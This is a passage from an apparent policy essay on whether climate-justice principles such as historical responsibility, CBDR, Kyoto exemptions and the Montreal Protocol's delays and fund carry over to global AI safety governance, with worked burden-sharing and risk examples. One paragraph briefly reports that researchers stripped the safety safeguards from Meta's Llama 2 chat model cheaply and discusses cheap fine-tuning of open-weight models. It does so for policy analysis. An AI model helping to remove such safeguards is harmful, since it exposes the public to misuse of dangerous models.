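Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, calls this the "beneficiary pays" principle and points out that it can require payment from someone who never polluted. He rejects it for past emissions because of a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Without the Industrial Revolution, different couples would have met and had different children. No one alive today can therefore say that industrialization made them better off than they would otherwise have been, because without it they would not exist.

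AI avoids several of these difficulties. Many of the people who burned coal in 1900 are dead, while the leading AI companies are still in business and most of their founders are alive. Nearly everyone who gains from AI today was born before it came into wide use, so Parfit's puzzle hardly arises.

Ignorance is also a weaker excuse for AI developers than for early industrial polluters. Victorian factory owners could not have known what carbon dioxide would do. Shue argues that it would be unfair to punish them but fair to hold them responsible for the damage. *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (Caney 2010) is more lenient, holding that polluters who could not have known owe no more than they gained. AI developers have publicly discussed catastrophic risks for years, so they could hardly plead ignorance if a catastrophe occurred.

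So the usual philosophical objections to historical responsibility have less force against AI than against carbon. What is missing is the history of harm.

### Why carbon suits the argument

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so much of what a power station emitted decades ago is still there, even if the station has since closed. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) puts the concentration for 2025 at 425.7 parts per million, about 52 per cent above the pre-industrial level. Governments count emissions in tonnes, by country. Some of the harm has already happened, and Caney cites research that attributed the European heatwave of 2003 to human influence on the climate.

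Nobody can trace one flood to one factory, but Caney thinks polluters can still pay as a group, each in proportion to its emissions. This works because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from.

AI has no unit for measuring past responsibility comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Training compute is the obvious substitute, since chips and electricity can be counted, but it measures activity rather than harm. Two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on what they learned, what safeguards the developer added and who can use them. The harms that worry people most, such as humans losing control of an AI system or someone using one to build a weapon that kills millions, have not happened. Other AI harms, such as fraud, have already occurred, but their victims usually have a claim against a particular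 culprit.

A defender of the contribution argument could say that climate science is uncertain too. Caney quoted a range of 1.4 to 5.8°C for warming by 2100. He argues that such uncertainty makes the principle that polluters should pay hard to apply, but not wrong, and that anyone who wants to prevent harm has to know its causes, whoever pays. Applied to AI, this means the ability argument can establish who should pay for safety, but not which measures work. The reply is fair, but the climate range describes how much warming a known gas will cause, whereas experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all.

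A better defence is that exposing people to danger without their consent already wrongs them, as a drunk driver wrongs other road users even if he hits no one. This could make reckless AI development wrong today, but it is much less clear that it creates a lasting debt. If a developer withdraws a model that never hurt anyone, most of the danger ends, though copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation, much as carbon stays in the atmosphere.

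A fair share of AI development is also hard to define. McLaughlin, in a thesis on sharing climate burdens, defines historical responsibility as overuse of the global emissions sink, meaning the planet's limited capacity to absorb carbon. According to CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025), the world can emit another 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before it uses up the budget for 1.5°C of warming. Divided equally among about eight billion people, that is some 21 tonnes each. Caney thinks equal shares would be unfair to the poor, but he and his opponents still have a quantity to divide. An AI developer doesn't draw down a known stock of safety that others could have used, so nobody can calculate how far it has exceeded its share.

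Applying the argument to AI also requires deciding whom to bill. Caney lists individuals, companies, states and international institutions as possible polluters. He says that treating states as the polluters makes sense only if nobody can measure the others' emissions, or if the state is answerable for what it allowed. Carbon emissions are hard to measure because billions of people burn fuel, but only a small number of companies train frontier models, so it would be simpler to bill the companies. Assigning a company to one country can also be awkward, since its headquarters, data centre and investors may be in three different countries.

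States do have to supervise companies. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change that covers the conduct of private actors under a state's jurisdiction or control, according to *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague*, a commentary from the Belgian law centre CeDIE. A similar duty for AI would require governments to regulate their developers from now on, but would leave open whether governments owe anything for the past.

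One form of "polluter pays" would carry over to AI fairly easily. Shue contrasts his own principle with a weaker one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1974. That version requires producers to include the cost of future pollution in their prices. A government could similarly require AI developers to carry insurance and compensate anyone their systems injure, without knowing anything about past training runs. But the money would go to victims in rich and poor countries alike, and a developing country that suffered no injury would get nothing.

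### The debt for data, labour and minerals

The best reply to these objections is that past responsibility can rest on how companies built AI, whatever it may do later. Campaigners complain of "AI extractivism", meaning the low-paid labelling of training data and the natural resources that AI takes from the South. Companies have also used people's writing and pictures without asking them. These things have already happened, and at least some of them can be measured in hours, tonnes or litres, so the case that a debt exists does not depend on predicting a catastrophe.

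Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, quotes the campaigners as saying that communities in the South provide the "scaffolding for the AI economy" without the power to shape it or benefit from it. Lack of power is a serious complaint, but Shue's principle requires that one party imposed a cost on another without consent.

An AI company could base part of its defence on an argument from Shue. He considers the claim that poor countries also gained from industrialisation, through medicines and new technology, and replies that they mostly had to pay for these things and so owed nothing more. The company could say that it likewise paid for its minerals and data labelling. To show that it still owes a debt, its critics would have to show that the price was unfair or that part of the burden fell on people outside the sale.

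The argument from past responsibility is stronger for some inputs to AI than for others. Companies that used data without permission often paid nothing, so no sale settled any debt. Villagers whose river a mine has polluted were not party to the sale of its metal, so that sale did not settle what they may be owed. Labour is a harder case because workers accepted the wage, and whether that counts as consent depends on what else they could have done. Companies also used the work of many unpaid writers in rich countries, so whatever they owe for data is not owed only to the South.

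Campaigners can find a stronger version of this argument in Caney's work on the ability to pay. Some climate costs can't suitably be charged to the polluter, for example because the polluter is dead or very poor. Caney assigns these costs to the wealthy and asks more of those whose wealth has unjust origins. He first applied this to wealth from excessive emissions, then extended it to wealth from slavery or stolen land. He reasons that rich people usually give three reasons for not paying: taxing them harms growth, it restricts their liberty, and they came by their money fairly. People with unjust wealth can't give the third reason.

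On this view, campaigners would only need to show that some AI fortunes came partly from unfair dealing, not that exploitation made AI more dangerous. The owners would then have less reason to refuse a larger share of a common cost. This is probably the most defensible historical argument about AI. But it applies to companies and their shareholders much more than to countries, and it only adjusts the amount the rich would already owe based on their ability to pay.

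It also doesn't show that all developing countries are owed something. A company might owe something to a mining district in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it would not owe the same to Uruguay merely because both countries belong to the G77. The natural remedies for such debts are higher wages, royalties, payment for data and river cleanup, which have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

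### Splitting a $10 billion bill

An invented example shows how much the choice of argument can change what each country pays. Suppose three countries need to raise $10 billion a year for a common AI fund. A accounts for 70 per cent of all past training compute, B for 20 and C for 10. Their shares of income are 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and their shares of AI revenue are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Each country pays its share of the chosen measure multiplied by $10 billion.

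| Basis for payment | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution: past training compute | $7 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Ability: total income | $4 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Benefit: AI revenue | $6 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |

A pays the most in every row, so all three arguments lead to the same largest payer, much as Shue found for climate change. What the others pay depends on the argument used. C would pay three times as much by ability as by contribution, and B would save $1 billion a year if the others accepted compute as the measure. Caney notes that his approach and "polluter pays" identify the same people only where all the polluters are rich and all the rich have polluted, which doesn't describe B and C very well.

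The ability row is also cruder than Shue's approach, because it assigns every country the same percentage of its income. In his example, three people have incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year. A flat rate of one third would leave the poorest with $600, but surviving where they live costs $750. Shue therefore prefers rates that rise with wealth.

To apply this to the fund, suppose A and B have 100 million people each and C has 600 million, so that income per person in C is an eighth of A's. If the rate rises in step with income per person, each country's weight is

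total income × income per person.

In relative units this is 40 × 40 = 1,600 for A, 30 × 30 = 900 for B and 30 × 5 = 150 for C. A now pays about $6.0 billion, B $3.4 billion and C $0.6 billion. C pays less than under the contribution argument, and this result does not depend on blaming A.

Caney combines the two approaches. In his view, polluters should pay for what they caused unless this would push them below a decent standard of living, and the wealthy should cover the rest. If C is too poor to pay its $1 billion for past compute, A and B would split that sum in a four-to-three ratio, based on their incomes. A would then pay about $7.6 billion, B $2.4 billion and C nothing.

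Revenue is a poor measure of benefit because it ignores sellers' costs and users' gains. A company can have huge revenue and still lose money. Farmers in C who translate documents with a free chatbot benefit from AI even though no company in C earns anything from it. Counting such gains would raise C's bill, but nobody has a good way to do it.

The contribution row has a different weakness, which is that it would soon be out of date. Suppose the world's training compute grows fivefold each year. If the latest year counts as 1, the year before was 1/5, the one before that 1/25, and so on:

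1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25

The latest year therefore makes up 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 per cent, of the all-time total. The year before makes up another 16 per cent, and all earlier years together account for the remaining 4 per cent.

Carbon is very different. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) projects 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels for the year. For the total one can start from a figure Caney quotes, 329 billion tonnes of carbon since 1751, which runs to about 2006 and equals roughly 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Annual emissions rose from about 30 billion tonnes in 2006 to 38 billion in 2025, so the 19 years since then add something like 650 billion. The latest year is then 38 out of about 1,850, or 2 per cent. (Both figures leave out deforestation and other land use, which added 4.1 billion tonnes in 2025.)

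This difference would matter a great deal to the fund's negotiators. Suppose C catches up and does half of next year's training, while A does 40 per cent and B 10. If all compute used so far is 100 units, next year adds 400. C's share of the total becomes (10 + 200) ÷ 500, or 42 per cent, and its bill rises from $1 billion to $4.2 billion in a single year. By contrast, a country with 10 per cent of all past carbon emissions that somehow produced half of next year's would still have less than 11 per cent of the total.

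A could shed its responsibility just as fast. If it stopped training for two years while the world total kept growing fivefold a year, its share would fall from 70 per cent to under 3 per cent. Its companies would keep the customers, engineers and money they had gained, but these count under the benefit and ability arguments.

Historical responsibility appeals to developing countries in climate talks partly because rich countries can't quickly reduce their share of past emissions. With training compute growing at this speed, historical responsibility is nearly the same as current activity, so a developing country that succeeds in AI would soon be among the countries with the most responsibility. The effect weakens if growth slows, but even if compute only doubled each year, the latest year would make up half of the total, still far more than 2 per cent.

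### China, and who counts as developed

Carbon Brief's *ICJ* notes that "developing" in UN climate talks covers countries with high emissions as well as low ones. China, the hardest case, is outside Annex I of the climate convention, although by 2006 it emitted more carbon dioxide than the United States (6,220 million tonnes against 5,801 million).

Caney argued in 2010 that China should still not have to pay in full. Its emissions in 2006 were 4.7 tonnes per person, compared with 19.3 in the United States. Its people were much poorer, and he thought nobody should have to pay for emissions they need to survive. China has grown much richer since then, so these figures are no longer enough to decide whether it should pay in full, even for climate.

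The argument from population works badly for frontier AI. A country of more than a billion people needs more heating and cooking fuel than one of 300 million, which is a good reason to compare emissions per person. But the danger from a frontier model doesn't depend on how many people live in its developer's country. Nobody needs a frontier training run to stay alive either, although a government may well say that it needs AI for development.

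How much China would owe depends on the measure. Lean describes the United States and China as the two countries leading AI development, so China would owe a lot based on contribution. It would also owe a lot based on total income, but considerably less based on income per person. The evidence on benefit is thin. Lean cites an analysis by the think tank RAND of visits to the websites of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. American models received about 93 per cent of the visits in August 2025 and Chinese models around 6 per cent. These figures understate China's reach, because people can run its open-weight models on their own machines without visiting a website. They may not understate its revenue by much, since a downloaded model often earns its developer nothing.

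If the G77 demanded payment according to contribution, one of the largest bills would thus go to China.

In its July 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice called CBDR a "cardinal principle" of the climate treaties. It said that parties' obligations may differ according to their economic situation, historic contribution to emissions and capabilities. The principle guides how to read the treaties, the court said, but is not an obligation on its own. According to a University of Auckland commentary, the court also observed that a country's status is not static, because its circumstances keep changing. The commentary concludes that countries lie along a spectrum rather than in two camps.

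On that reading, China's place outside Annex I does not determine its obligations. The opinion is advisory and concerns climate change, so it doesn't bind anyone on AI. But a government that cites CBDR as a model for AI will now find it hard to argue that "developing" is a permanent status.

Some critics think the court gave history too little weight. The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) argues that the judges acknowledged past emissions but made present capabilities the main practical test. They asked whether a state has taken enough care given its means, but did not explain how past emissions should change the answer. The article warns that poorer countries' claims for money they believe they are owed may then look like requests for voluntary aid. It adds that richer countries stress present capabilities to get more from other large emitters. The Like-Minded Developing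 Countries, a negotiating group that includes China and India, prefer to stress history.

A strict principle of historical responsibility for AI would go further than anything climate negotiators have ever agreed to. In the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed that countries with greater past emissions should bear greater responsibility. The proposal went to a technical body, and Caney thought it unlikely to take effect.

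An AI agreement might do better to avoid the word "developed". It could place safety duties on any state whose companies train models above a certain size, and set payments by income per person. China would then have the full safety duties but pay at a moderate rate. A rich country with no frontier developers, such as Switzerland, would have few of the duties but pay at a high rate. Some academic writing on AI already leans towards capability. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) cites CBDR as a major example of how international law can take account of what states are able to do.

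### The carbon from data centres

The argument from past responsibility applies directly to AI's own emissions. Carbon dioxide from a power station that supplies a data centre is the same as any other carbon dioxide, and the climate treaties already cover it. The problems with applying historical responsibility to catastrophic risk do not arise for these emissions, because carbon dioxide accumulates, can be measured in tonnes and is already doing harm.

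Ray (2022), in *Common but Different Futures*, proposed reviving an overhauled form of CBDR for this purpose. She found that the four big cloud companies she examined had 39.5 per cent of their availability zones (clusters of data centres) in the United States. In the Asia-Pacific region, the fastest-growing market, most data centres were in developed economies such as Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa had little computing power. These figures are more than four years old, and the industry has grown enormously since, but they show that one can at least attempt a count by country.

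The amounts are harder to establish. Ray complained that operators disclosed too little about their energy use and power sources, so estimates varied widely. Emissions depend heavily on the source. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. Gas-fired power emits around 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a data centre running on gas would emit 3.5 million tonnes a year, or about 0.01 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. With coal the figure would be roughly double, and with solar power close to zero. Ray also doubted that more efficient data centres would solve the problem, because cheaper computing may lead people to use more of it.

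The usual way of counting emissions could work against poorer countries, because national inventories record emissions where they occur. If a company from a rich country trains its model in a poorer one on electricity from coal, the poorer country reports the carbon dioxide while the company books the revenue at home. Ray warned of new forms of "emissions dumping" and urged developing countries to help write the standards for AI-related emissions early. A rule that assigned the emissions to the company, or to the country where it earns its money, would address this problem directly. It would not reduce the risk from dangerous models, which can be trained on solar power.

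## Can poorer countries be exempted from AI safety rules?

Governments could probably exempt poorer countries from many AI rules at little risk to anyone else, but it would be dangerous to exempt them from rules on training the most capable models. Most developing countries would gain almost nothing from that exemption, because nobody trains such models there. It would mainly benefit a country that wanted to host foreign companies trying to avoid the rules. Lighter and later duties are therefore the part of CBDR that bears most directly on catastrophic risk, whatever the argument for the unequal burden.

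### Adding up harm, or waiting for one failure

The harm from greenhouse gases depends on total emissions. If an exempt country emits 2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide and all the others cut their emissions by 40 per cent, world emissions fall by 39.2 per cent. To reach the full 40 per cent, the others would only have to cut theirs by 40.8 per cent.

Other dangers arise if anyone, anywhere, fails to prevent them. As long as smallpox circulated in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) begins with a 2023 quotation from the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote that global AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". The World Internet Conference,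 a Beijing-based organisation, calls the same idea the "barrel effect" in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). A barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave, and a gap in one country's rules could likewise put the whole world at risk.

The comparison needs some care, because most countries are not links in this chain at all. Suppose ten sites in the world train frontier models. With good rules, each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of an accident that harms everyone, and without rules the chance is 1 per cent. If p is the chance at each site and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

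1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

| Arrangement | Chance of an accident per year |
|---|---|
| Rules cover all ten sites | 1.0% |
| One site is in an exempt country | 1.9% |
| All ten sites move to exempt countries | 9.6% |

A country with no site adds nothing to the total risk, whether or not it is exempt. Exempting a country with one site nearly doubles the risk, and the other nine would have to become perfectly safe to cancel that out. The risk in the last row is as high as it would be with no rules. So the most important factor is how easily the dangerous work can move.

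### What an exemption would save

Very few countries have the resources to break a rule on training frontier models. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a forecast that the cost of training leading models will reach $1 billion by 2027, and reports that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access. According to the World Internet Conference, the Global North has 75 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Africa has less than 1 per cent. Relative to income per person, AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed ones.

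Rules on ordinary AI are more of a burden, because part of the cost of complying is the same for small and large projects. Suppose a safety assessment costs $2 million. That adds 0.2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it is ten times the budget of a $200,000 project that adapts an open-weight model for Kenyan farmers.

Governments also need people to enforce the rules. By July 2025, about 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies, according to Okolo and Raji, while AI bills in Nigeria and Kenya were still before their legislatures. One Nigerian bill calls for risk assessment but does not sort AI systems by risk level, which makes it hard to exempt harmless ones. Critics of the Kenyan bill said it lacked effective enforcement. Fiji plans to have a national AI framework by 2027.

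The harm from ordinary AI is also mostly local. If a Peruvian bank uses a biased program to decide on loans, the victims are mainly Peruvians, and Peru can reasonably decide how much to spend on preventing that harm. Other countries lose little by letting Peru decide.

The World Internet Conference complains that developing countries often carry heavy compliance burdens but have little influence over the rules. It proposes a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism", in which obligations depend on a country's level of development, technological capacity and existing governance. It cites CBDR and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries as precedents. The leading developers would still have to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them.

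This is compatible with the barrel effect only if developers' duties still apply when they work abroad. The proposal refers to "technologically leading developers", which suggests the duties would still apply, but it also assigns obligations by country. It doesn't explain what happens when a leading developer trains its model in a country with few obligations.

### What the 2023 predictions got right

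Abungu and colleagues argued that researchers who worry about an AI catastrophe were wrong to concentrate on the United States, China and Europe. They expected countries such as India and Singapore to matter because of their supercomputers, data centres, data workers and programmers. Three years later, their argument looks strongest on data centres and open-weight models.

India had deployed 18 supercomputers through a national programme when they wrote. The fastest, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Officials put its peak speed on AI work at about 410 petaflops, or 4.1 × 10^17 operations per second. California's 2025 AI safety law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. At peak speed, AIRAWAT would need

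10^26 ÷ (4.1 × 10^17) = 2.4 × 10^8 seconds,

or almost eight years, to do that much training. By late 2025, however, the Indian government had arranged subsidised access to about 38,000 AI chips. If they were all as fast as Nvidia's H100 and worked together at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could do the job in about two and a half months. In reality they are a mixture of chips spread across many providers, and the largest training runs have gone well past 10^26. The prediction about supercomputers has not come true, but it is less far-fetched than AIRAWAT made it look.

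Abungu and colleagues also thought nobody was likely to ban India from getting the most powerful chips. They were right, but only narrowly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including India, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

They cited estimates that Brazil and India had 4 per cent of the world's data centres in 2021, and that between 325 and 1,400 sites worldwide had the 10 megawatts then thought enough for an AI supercomputer. They argued that training could happen far from a company's headquarters, because it needs much less constant contact with users than running a chatbot does. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with a hundred times the 10-megawatt minimum. That October, Google announced a $15 billion project in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam.

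Sites like these may mainly run finished models for customers, and the largest known training sites are still in the United States. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. A company could also move its training to avoid a safety rule.

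The prediction about data workers has become the least plausible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Abungu and colleagues reported that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had hired people in Kenya to label data for about $13 to $16 a day. They suggested that governments raise the minimum wage for this work and tax the contractors more heavily, which would make advanced AI more expensive to build, but admitted that the leading companies might simply pay. Doubling a $15 daily wage for 1,000 workers over 250 days would cost $3.75 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Developers now rely more on feedback from other AI models and on problems whose answers a computer can check, so these governments probably have even less leverage than in 2023.

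Open-weight models raise a different problem, because anyone who has one can fine-tune it, which means training it further for a new purpose. A technique called LoRA makes this cheap. It leaves the original parameters alone and trains two much smaller tables of numbers whose product is added to them. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 parameters and a LoRA size of 8, the number to train falls from

8,192 × 8,192 ≈ 67 million to 2 × 8,192 × 8 ≈ 131,000,

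or about 0.2 per cent of the original.

Abungu and colleagues correctly expected some companies to keep releasing powerful models in this form. Their main example was Meta, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek now release many of the strongest. They also predicted that programmers in India or Singapore could turn such models into equally powerful and possibly dangerous ones. Part of their evidence was Vicuna, a chatbot made by fine-tuning a Meta model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 rated its answers at 92 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. They acknowledged that in stricter tests such models copied ChatGPT's style without gaining its knowledge, though better training data could narrow the gap.

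However, someone who starts with a model that is already dangerous only has to remove its safeguards, not make it more capable. Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model in 2023 with one chip and less than $200. A person in London can do it as easily as one in Lagos, and neither is likely to seek a regulator's approval. The best time to act is therefore before release, which is the responsibility of the few countries whose companies build the strongest models. Exempting small fine-tuners in Kenya adds little risk if those countries stop dangerous releases, and regulating the fine-tuners won't help much otherwise. Abungu and colleagues suggested lighter risk assessments for these developers at first, with official approval required before release if an assessment shows severe risk.

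### A list of exempt countries

Under Kyoto, a country either had an emissions target or did not. If a company moved a cement works from a country with a target to one without, the emissions dropped out of the first country's accounts. Economists call this leakage:

leakage rate = rise in exempt countries' emissions ÷ cut in bound countries' emissions.

In 2007 the UN's climate science panel put the likely leakage from Kyoto, meaning the share of bound countries' cuts offset by higher emissions elsewhere, at between 5 and 20 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, a cut of 100 million tonnes in the bound countries raises emissions elsewhere by only 20 million, so global emissions still fall by 80 million tonnes. Leakage is limited because factories and cement are expensive to move. Exempt countries' emissions also grew for other reasons. China's nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012, mostly because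 its economy boomed.

An AI treaty could exempt some countries, as the Kyoto Protocol did. Suppose Northland is bound by the treaty, Southland is exempt, and a Northland company trains a frontier model in Southland. The company breaks no rule, and Northland can truthfully report that no unsafe training takes place on its territory. The company can then send the model to Northland over the internet. A model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. The whole training run has moved to an exempt country, so leakage is 100 per cent, and one run may be enough to cause a disaster.

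Northland could close the gap by applying its rules to its companies wherever they work. A company might then set up a subsidiary in Southland or move there altogether, though its engineers and investors might object. Northland could also refuse to export chips to Southland, but then the exemption would be worth very little.

Kyoto's list is an especially poor fit for AI because it does not match countries' wealth. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are outside Annex I, but both are rich and have large data centre industries. An AI treaty that used the list would exempt some of the places best able to host frontier training.

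### A delay, with money and a trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it gave developing countries extra time instead of an exemption. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Developed countries stopped making and importing them by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, while developing countries had until 2010.

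In 1990 the parties also agreed to create a fund for the extra costs that developing countries would face, such as converting a refrigerator factory to use other chemicals. Developed countries have since paid in more than $4 billion. Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that runs the fund, and a vote passes only with a majority in each group. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the fund.

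The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members and, later, stop selling to them. Every UN member has now joined. The Kyoto Protocol had no such penalty, and the United States stayed out.

If Southland had a ten-year delay under a similar AI treaty, the Northland company could still train there legally. The trade ban would not stop it, because Southland would be a member in good standing. Ten years is also too long for AI, because if training compute grew fivefold a year, as in the earlier common fund example, the largest run would be 25 times bigger after two years.

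Montreal's limit of 0.3 kilograms suggests a remedy. A developing country got extra time only while its use stayed small, so Southland could have its delay only while nobody trained a frontier model there. The delay would end when the company arrived, and a fund could help Southland pay for inspectors. If Southland refused to join the treaty, members could refuse to sell it chips or buy AI services from it.

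Cheating on AI safety rules would be harder to detect than cheating on the CFC ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. A study in 2019 traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. An illegal training run leaves no trace in the air that scientists abroad could measure, though a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. An AI catastrophe might also be irreversible, whereas the ozone layer could recover from a few years of cheating.

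### Rules that follow the model

A treaty could avoid the question of which countries to exempt by basing developers' duties on the AI model rather than the country. The EU's AI Act comes close to this. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The law covers any model placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

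Suppose the Northland company's training run in Southland uses 5 × 10^26 operations. That is well above the EU's threshold, so the threshold's duties apply even though Southland is poor. A developer in Southland that fine-tunes a small model to translate legal documents has no such duties, and would have none if it moved to Germany. Most poor countries would in effect be exempt, without anyone having to list them.

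The company could still escape a law based on sales by keeping the model for its own research. A treaty would have to cover the training itself, so Southland would need to let inspectors into the data centre. Abungu and colleagues proposed that a host country require companies to report large training runs and to pause them if a model shows dangerous abilities and signs of pursuing the wrong goals. They also proposed that the country send inspectors without warning, cooperate with American or international regulators, and make data centre owners check who is renting their computers. A country with two large data centres could do most of this with a small office.

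Compute is a convenient trigger because inspectors can estimate it before training starts, but a fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate measure of capability over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes too little compute to ever reach such a threshold.

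A capability threshold, based on what a model can do in tests, addresses the danger more directly. But nobody can test a model fully until it exists, and the World Internet Conference notes that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. It would make sense to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what else their developers must do.

Military models would probably remain outside any such rule. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of civilian AI rules, notes similar exceptions elsewhere. If Southland's army hired the Northland company to build its model, perhaps neither would have any duties under the rule.

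### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to make host countries take responsibility. A new International AI Organization would certify states whose regulation meets international standards, but not companies or individual projects. States could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified places, and refuse to export AI chips to those places. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-wrote the report, later co-led the World Internet Conference programme that proposed differentiated duties.

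Moving to Southland would no longer help the Northland company avoid the rules. If Southland lacked a certificate, the company would struggle to get chips into the country or sell its model's services abroad. If Southland had one, its regulator would have to supervise the training.

The import ban would be hard to enforce for ordinary goods. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem when they considered restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them, and they decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Controls on chips and on access to the models look more practical.

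Certification could also penalize countries for being poor. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the Financial Action Task Force, which checks countries' rules against money laundering, as an example of this kind of monitoring. The task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and IMF researchers estimated in 2021 that being listed reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. A country with no frontier training could be harmed in the same way because it lacks a regulator, even though it doesn't need one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* recommends helping countries meet the standards, partly because future rules may limit access to powerful AI where governance is inadequate.

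Nuclear safeguards already offer a cheaper solution. About a hundred states with little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol" with the IAEA, which suspends most of the usual checks, but they still promise not to make nuclear weapons. Under the current rules, a state no longer qualifies once it decides to build a nuclear facility. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol at the end of 2024 as it prepared to start its first reactor. An AI treaty could similarly certify a country that declares it has no data centre above a certain size and promises to report any that companies plan to build. Southland would need inspectors only once the Northland company applied for a building permit.

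## Which climate institutions have been copied or proposed for AI?

Governments have created a science panel for AI, but an AI technology centre and an AI fund like those for climate change are only proposals. An important difference from the climate panel is that governments do not approve what the AI panel's scientists write. The proposed centre and fund mostly lack money. The climate record suggests that governments could raise a small voluntary fund for AI, but that poor countries could not rely on it from one year to the next.

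### How governments approve climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, publishes long reviews of existing research, written by scientists from many countries. Each report comes with a much shorter Summary for Policymakers (SPM). Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary, then meet to "approve the SPM line by line" (IPCC, 2024). They "accept" the full report, which means they endorse it without going through the text in this way. In a companion factsheet on endorsement, the IPCC (2024) calls the process a dialogue between the governments that use a report and the scientists who write it.

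Approval requires consensus. If a delegate objects to a sentence, the authors explain the evidence and the delegates look for wording that everyone can accept. Governments can ask for different wording, as MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, explains, but the authors can refuse a change that the long report does not support. A government can therefore soften or delay a sentence much more easily than insert a false one. A lead author of the IPCC's report on climate change and land described one of these sessions in ECO Magazine, with five days scheduled for a summary of about 40 pages, plus a reserve day that delegates often need.

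Governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved. De Pryck (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, argues that the approval procedure makes states active participants in the assessment and gives them a sense of ownership. It also makes the text longer and sometimes weaker. Government review and approval have lengthened recent summaries by 17 to 53 per cent. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which relies on the one news service allowed in the room, reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message of the 2023 summary.

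Governments may not treat an IPCC report as their own even after approving its summary. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

### What the G77 asked for and what it got

On 19 February 2025 Iraq told negotiators in New York that the G77 wanted an AI panel with a governance model "akin to the IPCC". Government representatives would make up the panel's plenary, and member states would elect a bureau to lead it, with seats shared fairly among regions. Independent experts in working groups would do the writing. The G77 also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly about developing countries, which goes beyond what the IPCC does. The G77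 did not say whether the plenary would approve texts line by line.

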